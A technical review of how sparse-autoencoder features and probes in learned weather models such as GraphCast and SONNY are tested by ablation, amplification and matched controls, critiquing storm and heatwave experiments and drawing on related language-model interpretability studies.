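Gu and Last's second experiment used seven cyclones that intensified rapidly: Wilma (2005), Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Michael (2018), Haishen and Goni (2020), and Ida (2021). They started each forecast from the ERA5 state just before the storm intensified and ran it for 96 hours. At every step, they reduced one feature within the disk around the storm's starting position to its usual level on storm-free dates. They targeted feature 2401, which they associate with convection, and feature 3316, which they associate with low-level vorticity.

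Suppressing the convection feature reduced deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and suppressing the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For the control features, the median reduction was less than 0.1 hPa. For comparison, the intact forecasts' minimum pressures differed from ERA5 by a median of 6.4 hPa across the seven storms. Expressing each storm's loss as a share of its total deepening would also help, since a loss of 3 hPa matters more for a weak storm than for a strong one.

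These effects are well above the noise. Gu and Last list two errors for each storm's unmodified forecast, one from each feature's set of runs. The two should be identical, but they differ by up to 0.28 hPa, and the researchers say repeated runs agreed to within 0.5 hPa. Every ablation study should run the unmodified forecast at least twice, because an effect smaller than the difference between those runs can't be trusted.

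Three of the storms also fall within GraphCast's training years, which Liu and colleagues give as 1979 to 2017 for the version with 37 levels. This would be a serious problem for a claim about forecast skill but matters less for a claim about what the network uses. It would still be worth checking whether the effect is as large in the four later storms.

MacMillan and Ouellette weakened the cyclone feature in forecasts of Hurricane Ida by 5%, 10% and 50%. The more they weakened it, the weaker the predicted storm became, and they say other cyclones responded similarly. However, they report no control feature. The graded response doesn't replace one, because subtracting more of almost any direction usually increases whatever effect it has. Cheon amplified the heatwave feature in SONNY and used a specific measure, the predicted temperature at two metres over Europe 24 hours ahead on five days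 of a heatwave in June 2019, but also tested no control direction.

The choice of measure determines which of Gu and Last's features looks important. The global z500 error shows that GraphCast depends on the grid-locked feature, but removing the vorticity feature barely changed that error, since storms cover so little of the earth. Measuring the storms' deepening shows that the vorticity feature matters too. To complete the comparison, someone would have to remove the grid-locked feature in the seven storm forecasts and measure how much deepening was lost.

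### How well the storm controls matched

The controls were very weak, so the contrast between 2.5 hPa and less than 0.1 hPa is less decisive than it looks. Gu and Last chose three features (3667, 2875 and 2850) that are centred in the tropics and are active worldwide about as often, to within 15%, as the features in the convection group (2401 and two others). They used the same three as controls for the vorticity feature. Inside the storms, however, the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection group, so suppressing the controls changed the hidden states very little.

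Suppose that a control feature had exactly as much effect as the convection feature for each unit removed. If the 2% ratio also holds for feature 2401 alone, suppressing the control would remove about

$$0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05\ \text{hPa}$$

of deepening. This is consistent with the observed result of less than 0.1 hPa. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a control that is irrelevant to storms from one that was hardly there to remove.

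In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network whose true features were known. Some of the learned directions matched a true feature almost perfectly, yet were never active when that feature was present. Ablating them had exactly zero effect. In some of these cases, adding the same direction to the hidden state still changed the output strongly and specifically. Ablating an inactive feature therefore provides no evidence about whether its direction matters.

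Gu and Last's other control avoids this problem. They drew five random directions at right angles to the convection features' directions, and at each node they moved the state as far along the random direction as the real intervention moved it. But they ran this control only for the group of three convection features, so neither single-feature result has a control matched in size.

Random directions are also a weak control. A random direction in a 512-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction. If the later layers respond mainly to a few dozen directions, a random edit will change the states very little along them, whereas an edit of the same size that removes any real feature might do considerable damage. Drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real hidden states would be a fairer comparison. But random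 directions can also push the states outside the range the network normally encounters, as Gu and Last note, which could exaggerate the control's damage.

### A better control for a storm feature

The most important property to match is the size of the edit at the nodes and times where the experimenter removes the target. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models. The researcher adds randomly chosen features to a control set $C$ until the vector to be removed is about as long as the target's:

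$$\Big|\ \big\lVert \textstyle\sum_{j \in C} f_j d_j \big\rVert - \lVert f_t d_t \rVert\ \Big| \le \tau\, \lVert f_t d_t \rVert$$

Here $f_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of control feature $j$, $f_t$ and $d_t$ are those of the target feature, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. In a storm experiment, $f_t$ would be the part of the target's activation above its storm-free level, because Gu and Last removed only that part.

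Controls are hard to choose inside a cyclone, because the features most active there are likely to be about the cyclone. A control should be active there for some other reason. Good candidates are features that are about equally active at the same nodes on storm-free dates, such as ones that mark warm ocean or the time of day. Gu and Last's operator would leave these features almost unchanged, because their activity during the storm is close to normal. The experimenter would instead have to subtract a fixed amount from them, equal in length to the amount removed from the target.

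*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching controls by activation size is practical on a large scale. The researchers removed features that respond to a single word from several language models and measured how much each model's score for that word fell. They compared each target feature with control features whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the target's. In Gu and Last's storms, the difference was a factor of about 50. Removing the targets lowered the scores significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model. Even for the quarter of targets with the weakest activations, removing the target did more damage than removing controls of similar strength, so activation size alone doesn't explain the result.

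If the convection feature were no different from three well-matched controls, it would still have the largest effect by chance one time in four. Adding more storms would not change this, because every storm tests the same four features. Using 19 controls, as Hod and colleagues did, reduces that chance to one in 20.

The experimenter should also measure general damage, because an edit can harm a model without causing the specific effect of interest. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly subtracting the directions of three target features made a language model write placeholders in 9.7% of its answers. Subtracting one unrelated group of three, matched so that the edit was the same size, never produced a placeholder, although it degraded 54.2% of the answers, compared with 4.2% for the target group. In a storm experiment, the experimenter should likewise report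 the errors in temperature, humidity and wind within the disk as well as the storm's deepening. If a control edit damages those fields as much as the target edit does but leaves the deepening intact, the target's effect on the storm is specific.

The existing results show that suppressing either feature weakens the predicted storms. Judged against a control matched in frequency, the forecast depends on both features for deepening. However, removing an equally large piece of the hidden state unrelated to storms might weaken the predicted storms as much.

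### Why a feature tied to the mesh might matter

The strongest clue to why GraphCast depends on a grid-locked feature is that some of its mesh nodes act as hubs, which MacMillan and Ouellette suggest the network might represent differently. Three quarters of the nodes receive messages from only six neighbours each, but the 42 nodes in the two coarsest meshes receive 35 or 36 messages each.

A hub's sum of 36 messages is likely to be much larger than an ordinary node's sum of six, and it includes information from thousands of kilometres away. All the nodes in a layer share one MLP, and a feature that marks the hubs would let the MLP process their sums differently. Zeroing that feature would make the MLP process hubs more like ordinary nodes, and the hubs' long connections could then spread the resulting errors around the world. This would explain a large effect on a global score, but nobody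 has tested it directly.

Gu and Last suggest a related explanation, that grid-locked features help carry signals from local weather features to the rest of the globe. If so, changing a storm's vorticity feature should affect distant weather less when the grid-locked feature is missing. For some measure $M$ of the weather far from the storm, the experimenter would compare

$$M(\text{both changed}) - M(\text{grid-locked feature removed})$$

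with

$$M(\text{vorticity changed}) - M(\text{intact})$$

If the idea is right, the first difference will be smaller in magnitude. In a preliminary test, Gu and Last removed one grid-locked feature, number 2954, while amplifying the vorticity feature. The removal barely affected the changes that the amplification produced.

That result counts slightly against the idea but doesn't rule it out. The other five grid-locked features could have carried the same signal, and so could the hidden states of the edges, which the edit didn't change. The vorticity feature may also have been a poor choice, because removing it barely affects the global forecast, so there may have been little distant effect to block. A stronger test would start with a local feature whose removal clearly changes the forecast elsewhere. The experimenter would then remove all six grid-locked features together and compare the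 effect with that of removing six ordinary features, chosen so that both removals change the same nodes' states by the same amount.

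## Amplifying a feature and what that adds to removal

Removing a feature tests whether the forecast needs it, while amplifying it tests whether it can change the forecast, and the two results can differ. Suppose two features both carry a storm's strength, each has the value 2, and the later layers use whichever is larger. Removing one changes nothing, because the other remains, but doubling one doubles the predicted strength. Now suppose there is only one such feature, and the later layers treat any value above 2 as 2. Removing it reduces the predicted strength from 2 to 0, but doubling it has no effect.

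Amplification can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. One example is the made-up network that stores pressure and vorticity but forecasts from pressure alone. Its penalized probe for vorticity had a tilted direction, $(-0.34,\ 0.94)$ when scaled to length one. Adding two units of this direction lowers the forecast pressure by 0.68 standard deviations. A meteorologist would expect more vorticity to come with a deeper low, but here the forecast changes only because the direction has a negative pressure component.

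For small edits, amplification is hardly a separate test at all. If $M$ is the forecast measure, $h$ the hidden state and $d$ the feature's direction, then in any smooth network

$$M(h + a\,d) \approx M(h) + a\; d \cdot \nabla M(h)$$

when $a$ is small. The slope $d \cdot \nabla M$ is the same for small positive and small negative values of $a$. If weakening a feature slightly weakens a storm, strengthening it slightly will almost certainly strengthen the storm. Larger pushes can tell the experimenter more, because they may reveal saturation, a threshold or a breakdown.

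An experimenter can amplify a feature by scaling its activation or by adding a fixed amount of its direction. Scaling multiplies the activation, so it has no effect at nodes where the feature is inactive. Adding the direction changes every node the experimenter chooses, including places where the network never uses the feature. For example, adding a heatwave direction over Antarctica creates a state unlike any in training.

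A direction that a probe reads well may still fail to move the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this in six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight points in training. The probes were almost perfect throughout. Xun added each probe's direction to the hidden state and measured $e$, the change in the model's preference for the designated answer. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for comparison:

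$$z = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, $z$ was between −2 and 2. In four of the other five, the push moved the answer the wrong way. It moved the answer the right way in only one, about as many as chance would produce in 48 tests. Xun's pushes had a fixed length, while the states' natural extent along these directions grew up to 57-fold, so the pushes became relatively weaker. However, Xun reports that the response also stayed flat at other strengths.

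### Scaling the cyclone feature in Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette both weakened and amplified GraphCast's cyclone feature in their Hurricane Ida experiment. They ran the ten-day forecast seven times, with the scaling parameter $\gamma$ at −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and applied the edit at every step. A value of 0.5 increases the feature's strength by 50%. The forecast started at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly.

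Amplifying the feature continued the trend from suppression, with a higher $\gamma$ producing a stronger storm. In six of the seven runs, Ida kept roughly the same track and weakened over land. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the storm grew out of control and became unphysical.

The runaway growth probably comes from repeating the edit at every step. Amplifying the feature strengthens the predicted storm, which becomes the next step's input and activates the feature more, and the edit then multiplies that larger activation. If the edit made a storm 2% stronger at each step, the storm would be 2.2 times as strong after 40 steps. At 5% per step, it would be seven times as strong. Suppression has the opposite feedback. The runaway growth therefore doesn't show that the network is especially sensitive to this feature. Amplifying the feature only at the first step would measure its own effect with much less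 of this feedback.

The orderly response shows that feature 3243 can change a storm's strength, but without a control it doesn't show that other features can't. It also isn't obvious which feature another experimenter should amplify. In one of the five layer-8 dictionaries that Liu and colleagues trained, feature 277 best matched the storms' positions, but feature 3984 followed their pressure patterns more closely.

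### Checking the amplified storm against physical laws

MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the edited forecasts still satisfied three physical relations. GraphCast predicts temperature, height and wind as separate numbers, and its architecture doesn't force them to be physically consistent.

The first relation is hydrostatic balance, in which the weight of the air matches the change of pressure with height. It fixes the thickness of the layer between two pressure levels:

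$$Z_k - Z_{k-1} = -\frac{R_d}{g}\;\bar T_v\; \ln\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

Here $Z$ is height, $p$ is pressure, $g$ is gravity, $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air (287 J/kg/K), and $\bar T_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture. Air averaging 273 K between 1000 and 500 hPa should form a layer about 5,540 m thick. A forecast with that temperature but a different thickness is inconsistent. MacMillan and Ouellette express the mismatch as a temperature. They note that ERA5 itself can be off by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa, and that the balance should partly fail near a hurricane, where air accelerates upwards.

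The second relation is conservation of mass:

$$\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf v_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$$

The first term measures how fast the horizontal wind $\mathbf v_h$ spreads air out, and $\omega$ is the vertical motion, measured as a change in pressure. Where winds converge, the air has to rise or sink.

Gradient-wind balance is more specific to cyclones. Around the eye, the inward pull of the pressure difference matches the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling air:

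$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta$$

where $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the speed of the circling wind and $f$ measures the effect of the earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, a 40 m/s wind 100 km from the eye requires the pressure surface to slope by about 1.9 m per kilometre. If an edit makes the slope 10% steeper, the wind should rise to about 42 m/s. A rise to 44 m/s, or no rise at all, would break the balance.

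At moderate values of $\gamma$, hydrostatic balance and mass conservation largely held. The winds calculated from the edited pressure field also matched GraphCast's predicted winds, so amplifying the feature had changed wind and pressure together, in close to the right proportion.

Such checks need a baseline other than zero. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, examined forecasts of Poly, a windstorm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023, from Bris, a learned model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. They compared Bris's departures from balance with those in a physics-based forecast and in the weather analyses, because real storms are partly out of balance too. For hydrostatic balance, they used the relative mismatch in thickness:

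$$\delta = \frac{\Delta\Phi - \Delta\Phi_{\text{balanced}}}{\Delta\Phi}$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the difference in geopotential across a layer. Nobody had edited Bris, yet it disrupted several balances substantially, mainly because fine-scale noise in its output created false gradients.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore repeated each calculation on smoothed fields. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) also smoothed the fields when it compared forecasts of Storm Ciarán from GraphCast and other models. It found no clear evidence that wind and pressure were less balanced in the learned models than in the physics-based ones. For an edited GraphCast forecast, the natural baseline is the run with $\gamma = 0$, smoothed in the same way and measured over the same area around the storm.

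Even a clearly successful test is hard to interpret. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether their result reflects the model's internal concept of a cyclone or its capacity for self-repair, where later layers compensate for an edit. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) supports this doubt. Hakim and Masanam gave the learned forecaster Pangu-Weather a badly unbalanced input, lowering the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m in one region but leaving the wind, the temperature and every other level at their winter averages. In the one-hour forecast, air flowed towards the low at about 5 m/s. By six hours, the wind had turned almost parallel to the height contours, and the low had partly filled, to 58 m below average.

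Pangu-Weather thus restored much of the balance within six hours, the length of one GraphCast step. If GraphCast does the same, it could turn many unbalanced edits into balanced storms, and the balance would be a property of the network rather than of feature 3243. An experimenter could test this by amplifying an unrelated feature inside the storm, with an edit of the same size, and running the same checks. If the balances hold equally well, they are not evidence about the cyclone feature.

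Learned models can also keep wind and pressure consistent while getting a storm's strength wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two ensemble forecasting models, FGN and GenCast. Both produced weaker cyclones than those in ECMWF's operational analyses. But the rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analyses. FGN learned this relationship even though its training objective scores each variable and location separately.

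An experimenter can also get a plausible extreme storm without editing a cyclone feature. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that amplification could generate unlikely storms with little computation. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generated such a storm by changing only the starting weather. They used gradient descent to find small changes that gave Hurricane Fiona (2022) a track like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They caution that their model doesn't resolve the hurricane's core.

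### A heatwave direction in SONNY

Cheon amplified a feature by adding its direction instead of scaling its activation. The direction came from KAN-SAE, a sparse autoencoder with a modified encoder, which Cheon trained on the 384-number hidden states of the weather transformer SONNY. The ordinary encoder that Cheon used for comparison calculates a score for each feature and sets negative scores to zero. KAN-SAE passes the score $t$ of feature $j$ through a curve that it learns for that feature:

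$$\phi_j(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{8} c_{jk}\, B_k(t)$$

Each $B_k$ is a smooth bump covering part of the range of scores, and training determines the nine coefficients $c_{jk}$. A feature can therefore stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply past a threshold. Cheon argues that this suits phenomena such as blocking, which may set in abruptly.

KAN-SAE had more features in use than the ordinary version, and its features were less correlated with each other, but it accounted for slightly less of the variance in the hidden states (84.2%, compared with 86.6%). The ordinary version might have used more of its features if Cheon had trained it with the remedy for dead features that MacMillan and Ouellette used. The comparison therefore doesn't support Cheon's conclusion that nonlinear curves are essential.

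Both versions use the same decoder, and each feature contributes along one direction. The learned curve affects only how active a feature is, so it does not change an edit that adds that direction.

Feature 590 was most active on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record European heatwave, and its activity peaked within 2 degrees of the event's centre. The ordinary autoencoder's best match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Cheon added $a$ units of the feature's direction $d_{590}$ to the hidden state, with $a$ between 0 and 2, on the five days from 25 to 29 June:

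$$x' = x + a\, d_{590}$$

At $a = 2$, the predicted temperature 24 hours ahead rose by 1.42 K on average over Europe, and by more than 3 K in parts of France and Iberia. The warming was almost linear in $a$ on every day, with $r^2$ above 0.99. Cheon concludes that the feature is a continuous scale of heatwave intensity.

The straight line doesn't support that conclusion, because the response to a small enough push is nearly straight along any direction in a smooth network, including directions unrelated to heat. The response can also curve considerably and still give a high $r^2$. If it were $a + 0.25a^2$, its slope would double between $a = 0$ and $a = 2$, yet a straight line fitted at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 would still have an $r^2$ of 0.99.

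The location of the push makes a straight line even more likely. Cheon intervened at SONNY's last full-width transformer block. *Sonny* (Cheon, 2026) describes only two operations after that block: a final layer, and a step that reassembles the patches into a map. If the push enters after the block and the final layer is close to linear, the warming at a patch is roughly

$$\Delta T \approx a\; w_T \cdot d_{590}$$

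where $w_T$ is the set of weights that turns the hidden state into temperature. Someone could calculate this product from the weights alone, without running a forecast. It would establish that the direction partly lines up with SONNY's temperature output, which is much less than showing that SONNY uses the feature to predict heatwaves.

A straight-line response would be more surprising if the push had to pass through many layers or several days of weather. In Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu-Weather, tropical lows that started less than about 5 hPa below normal pressure did not intensify, but stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes.

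Cheon also points out that the 500 hPa surface rose and sea-level pressure fell as Europe warmed, and takes both as consistent with the dynamics of a blocking high. But SONNY calculates all its output variables from the same hidden state. A direction learned from heatwave states would probably produce the usual heatwave pattern in every variable, whether or not the network had simulated any dynamics.

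It is harder to explain why the warming was confined to western Europe. The equation adds the same vector however active the feature is. If Cheon added it to every patch and only a near-linear final layer remained, all patches should have warmed by similar amounts. Cheon instead reports almost no change outside the region, and the largest response on the day when the feature was already most active. Both results would make sense if the added vector was scaled in proportion to the feature's activation. But then the map of warming would mostly show where the added vector was largest.

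Cheon did not test a control direction. A random direction would probably warm the forecast over Europe much less, because it would barely align with the temperature weights. A feature that follows ordinary summer warmth would be a more demanding control. If it warmed the forecast as much per unit as feature 590, the experiment would give no reason to call feature 590 a heatwave feature rather than a warmth feature.

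Cheon says in the abstract that steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, but gives steering results only for feature 590. Cheon traces feature 590 back to two features in SONNY's first layer, with correlations of 0.90 and −0.90, and calls them parts of a push–pull circuit. These correlations cover 500 days, so the seasons alone could produce much of them. Editing the two first-layer features and measuring the effect on feature 590 would test whether there is a circuit.

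### Choosing the strength after seeing the answer

Gu and Last also tried to improve forecasts by amplifying features. In the seven rapidly intensifying cyclones whose features they had suppressed, they multiplied the amount by which each feature's activation exceeded its storm-free level by a factor $a$. They varied $a$ from 1.25 to 3, separately for the convection and vorticity features. They scored the forecasts by the root mean square difference between the forecast minimum pressure and ERA5's while the storm was intensifying.

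With the best value of $a$ for each storm, amplifying the convection feature lowered the error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the vorticity feature lowered it by 42%. But a forecaster has to choose $a$ before knowing how the storm turns out. The best value for the convection feature was 1.25 for Haiyan, 1.5 for Haishen and 3 for Michael. At $a = 3$, Haiyan's error rose from 1.81 to 9.58 hPa.

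Choosing the best setting in hindsight also favours amplification automatically. If a sweep includes the unmodified forecast, its best setting can never do worse than that forecast. Even if each of the five amplified settings independently had only an even chance of lowering the error, at least one would lower it 97% of the time.

Gu and Last therefore repeated the comparison with a fairer rule. For each storm, they used the value of $a$ that gave the lowest median error on the other six. They also tested a standard statistical correction. For each lead time, it takes the average gap between ERA5 and the forecast in the other six storms and adds it to the predicted minimum pressure. The table gives the errors in hPa.

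| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best $a$ in hindsight | Convection, $a$ from other storms | Vorticity, $a$ from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
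| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

When the setting was chosen on other storms, amplifying the convection feature gave a higher median error than leaving the forecast alone. Small differences could decide the setting. For Haishen, $a = 2.5$ beat $a = 2$ on the other six storms by only 0.06 hPa, although Gu and Last's repeated runs could differ by 0.5 hPa. Choosing $a = 2.5$ raised Haishen's error from 7.02 to 12.88 hPa.

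The vorticity result holds up much better. The rule gave $a = 3$ for every storm, and all seven errors fell. But 3 was the highest value in the sweep, so the best setting may be higher, and we don't know at what value amplifying the feature would start to make storms too strong.

Bias correction did slightly better than the vorticity feature on the median and had the lowest error in four of the seven storms. Gu and Last point out that the comparison favours the correction, because they fitted it only to storms that intensified rapidly. However, they chose the amplification settings on the same kind of storm, so both methods had this advantage. They also note that the correction changes only the reported pressure, whereas amplification changes the whole predicted storm, including its wind and rain. That could be a benefit if the errors in wind and rain also fell, but the pressure score doesn't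 measure those errors.

All seven storms belong to a type that GraphCast usually forecasts as too weak. Almost any edit that deepens storms would reduce the error for these storms, but the same edit might ruin forecasts of storms that stayed weak. The test set should include storms that stayed weak as well, with all storms chosen by how they looked at the start of the forecast and not by how they developed.

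Gu and Last also amplified a group of three convection features at a single setting, $a = 2$, in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell in four of them, by 5% to 70%, and rose by 9% in the fifth. This is better evidence for convection than the hindsight figure, but Gu and Last don't report results for the vorticity features or the bias correction in these storms.

In Ida, Gu and Last also found that doubling a group of three vorticity features at every step had raised the cyclone feature's total activation in the region by about 65% after 48 hours. Supplying the true ERA5 states at every step raised it by about 85%. Gu and Last take this as a link between the edit and the model's internal representation of a cyclone, but the rise in activation adds little to the finding that the storm deepened. Each step's output is the next step's input, so the cyclone feature would respond to a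 deeper storm whatever had deepened it.

Another experiment by Gu and Last shows that a lower error is weak evidence of what an edit contains. They measured how GraphCast's layer-8 states differed between runs on true ERA5 inputs and free-running forecasts, and added this difference to the hidden states around each storm. The average difference from the other six storms lowered the error for five of the seven storms. Each storm's own difference, which should have been the better correction, lowered it for only four. Gu and Last call the test inconclusive.

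Using ERA5 as the truth also affects the ranking, because its minimum pressures for these storms are far too high. At $a = 3$, amplifying the convection feature produced an error of 16.10 hPa for Haishen because the predicted storm was so much deeper than ERA5's, but that storm was probably still weaker than the real one. If the forecasts were scored against direct observations, $a = 3$ might rank best, even though it looks excessive against ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues similarly note that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a forecast can agree with it and still be unrealistic.

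ERA5 is also GraphCast's training target, so a lower error means the edited forecast is closer to that target, but not necessarily to the actual storm. An experimenter who only wants to know whether a feature can change the forecast doesn't need a reference, just as with removal. They can also avoid the tuning by reporting the change in predicted pressure at every setting.

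## How ablation results mislead and how to check them

An ablation can make a feature that the forecast uses look unused, usually because the same information remains elsewhere in the network. It can also make an unused feature look important, because the edit also damages something else. Experimenters can look for signs of most of these errors, and the easiest check is to train one more probe.

### Refitting the probe

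If removing a probe's direction from GraphCast's hidden states doesn't change the forecast, the forecast may still depend on the property the probe reads. Before ruling that out, an experimenter should train a new probe on the edited states. If the new probe does as well as the old one, the ablation didn't remove the property.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ran this check on small four-layer networks with hidden states of 128 numbers. In one task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and predicts at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another, it reads brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. Jiang trained linear probes to read the correct answer from a layer, then projected out the probe's direction $\hat w$ while the network ran, replacing each hidden state $h$ with $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$.

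Refitted probes recovered almost all of the original score. In the first layer of a transformer trained on the bracket task, the original and refitted probes both scored 1.000. In the last layer of a Mamba network (which updates a running state instead of using attention) trained on the odd-or-even task, the original probe scored 0.987 and the refitted one scored 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each, 58 of the 60 refitted probes scored within 0.02 of the original.

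Matched controls would not have caught this. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions for each comparison and kept the 200 whose variance, $\mathrm{Var}(h \cdot \hat w)$, was closest to that of the probe's direction, normally within 20%. In the bracket-task transformer, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 64%, while removing a matched random direction lowered it by 0.0001% on average. The probe's direction did more harm than all 200 controls in each of the four comparisons, yet the answer was still there to read. (The size of the harm is uncertain. The appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% on the odd-or-even task, but the main text puts them at 4.9% or less.)

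Jiang explains the result with a state that stores a yes-or-no answer $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses the first copy, projecting that copy out leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe reads the second copy perfectly. The network fails if its later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second. Jiang concludes that we can't tell from the size of the drop, large or small, whether the network needs the answer. That is right about small drops, but a large drop still shows that this trained network depends on the direction that was removed, which is often what someone auditing a forecaster wants to know. It doesn't show that the network would fail without the property itself.

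To remove the property more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection and limited how many directions it could remove. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one with six possible answers, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The large losses are not very surprising, because Jiang erased the answer the network had to give, usually in its last layer. A property such as sea ice is at most an intermediate step in a weather forecast, so erasing it could easily reduce accuracy much less.

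One Mamba run gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5), and the network still solved the task. A result like this supports the claim that the later computation doesn't need the linearly readable property.

Thorough removal is harder in wider networks. With hidden states of 768 numbers, the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang's limit of 256 removed directions. On the bracket task, removing 100 of 128 directions lowered performance by 31% to 64% even when the directions were random. GraphCast's states have 512 numbers, so an experimenter may have to report a partial removal and how well the refitted probe still performs.

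Jiang also describes faults that can make a single-direction result meaningless. Researchers often rescale the channels to equal variance before fitting a probe. Converting the direction back divides each weight by its channel's standard deviation, which gives more weight to channels that barely vary. In a larger Mamba network, the converted direction had no more variance than a random one, and removing it worsened the forecast by 0.02%, whereas removing 255 directions on average worsened it by 89%. The probe and the edit must also act on the same vector. In GraphCast, the update that a layer computes differs from the running total after the layer adds it, and a direction fitted on one may mean nothing in the other.

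### When removing the answer hardly matters

An older experiment shows that a null result can mislead badly even after a more thorough removal. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used sentence pairs that differ in one noun phrase. Whether the first sentence implies the second depends only on how the two phrases are related, as "dog" is to "animal", and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I saw no dog" doesn't imply "I saw no animal".

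In one version of the language model RoBERTa, linear probes recovered the relation 81% of the time and the effect of the context 88% of the time. The model's accuracy was 79.8%. Removing either feature by iterative nullspace projection changed that by less than 0.1 points, and removing both together raised it by 0.3. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the directions for the correct answer. The probe's accuracy on the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In a version with different additional training, the same procedure lowered the model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

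Taken at face value, the smaller figure would mean that the classifier hardly uses its own answer. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the smaller figure to removing so few directions from a very large state. They also found that removing the same number of random directions never had an effect, so the random control couldn't help interpret the null result. They also tried keeping only the probe's directions and removing everything else, which gave results closer to what the task requires. That wouldn't work in a forecaster, which can't predict the weather from its ice directions alone. The nearest practical equivalent is to swap in the feature's value from another date.

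Another possible explanation is that the classifier used information that linear probes couldn't find. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a transformer to do modular division, with a small nonlinear network as its output layer. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. A failed linear refit therefore doesn't prove that a property is gone. The experimenter should also refit a small nonlinear probe, using the same training and test dates. Jiang tried nonlinear probes, but the reported scores are for unedited states and don't show what survived the erasure.

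### Later layers that compensate

Even when an ablation removes a feature completely, later layers can make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts. They passed each layer's output through the model's own output step to measure how much that layer directly raised the score of the predicted word. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and measured all the layers again. In their example, after they replaced the output of layer 18, layer 20 raised the word's score more than before.

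Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which would encourage other parts to take over, but this model's developers had not used such methods. Compensation could therefore arise in GraphCast without anyone training for it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts already counteract the ablated part in the intact model, rather than starting to compensate after it is removed. Suppose a GraphCast feature directly lowers a storm's predicted pressure by 6 hPa, and a later layer always cancels two thirds of whatever the feature does. Removing the feature then raises the pressure by only 2 hPa. That figure correctly measures how much the forecast changes, but it badly understates the feature's direct effect inside the network. Ablating a control with a much smaller direct effect could easily change the forecast as much if later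 layers don't counteract it.

To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true. They moved the one or two neurons that mattered most between their value for a statement, $a(x)$, and their value for its opposite, $a(x')$. Replacing the value with $v$ amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

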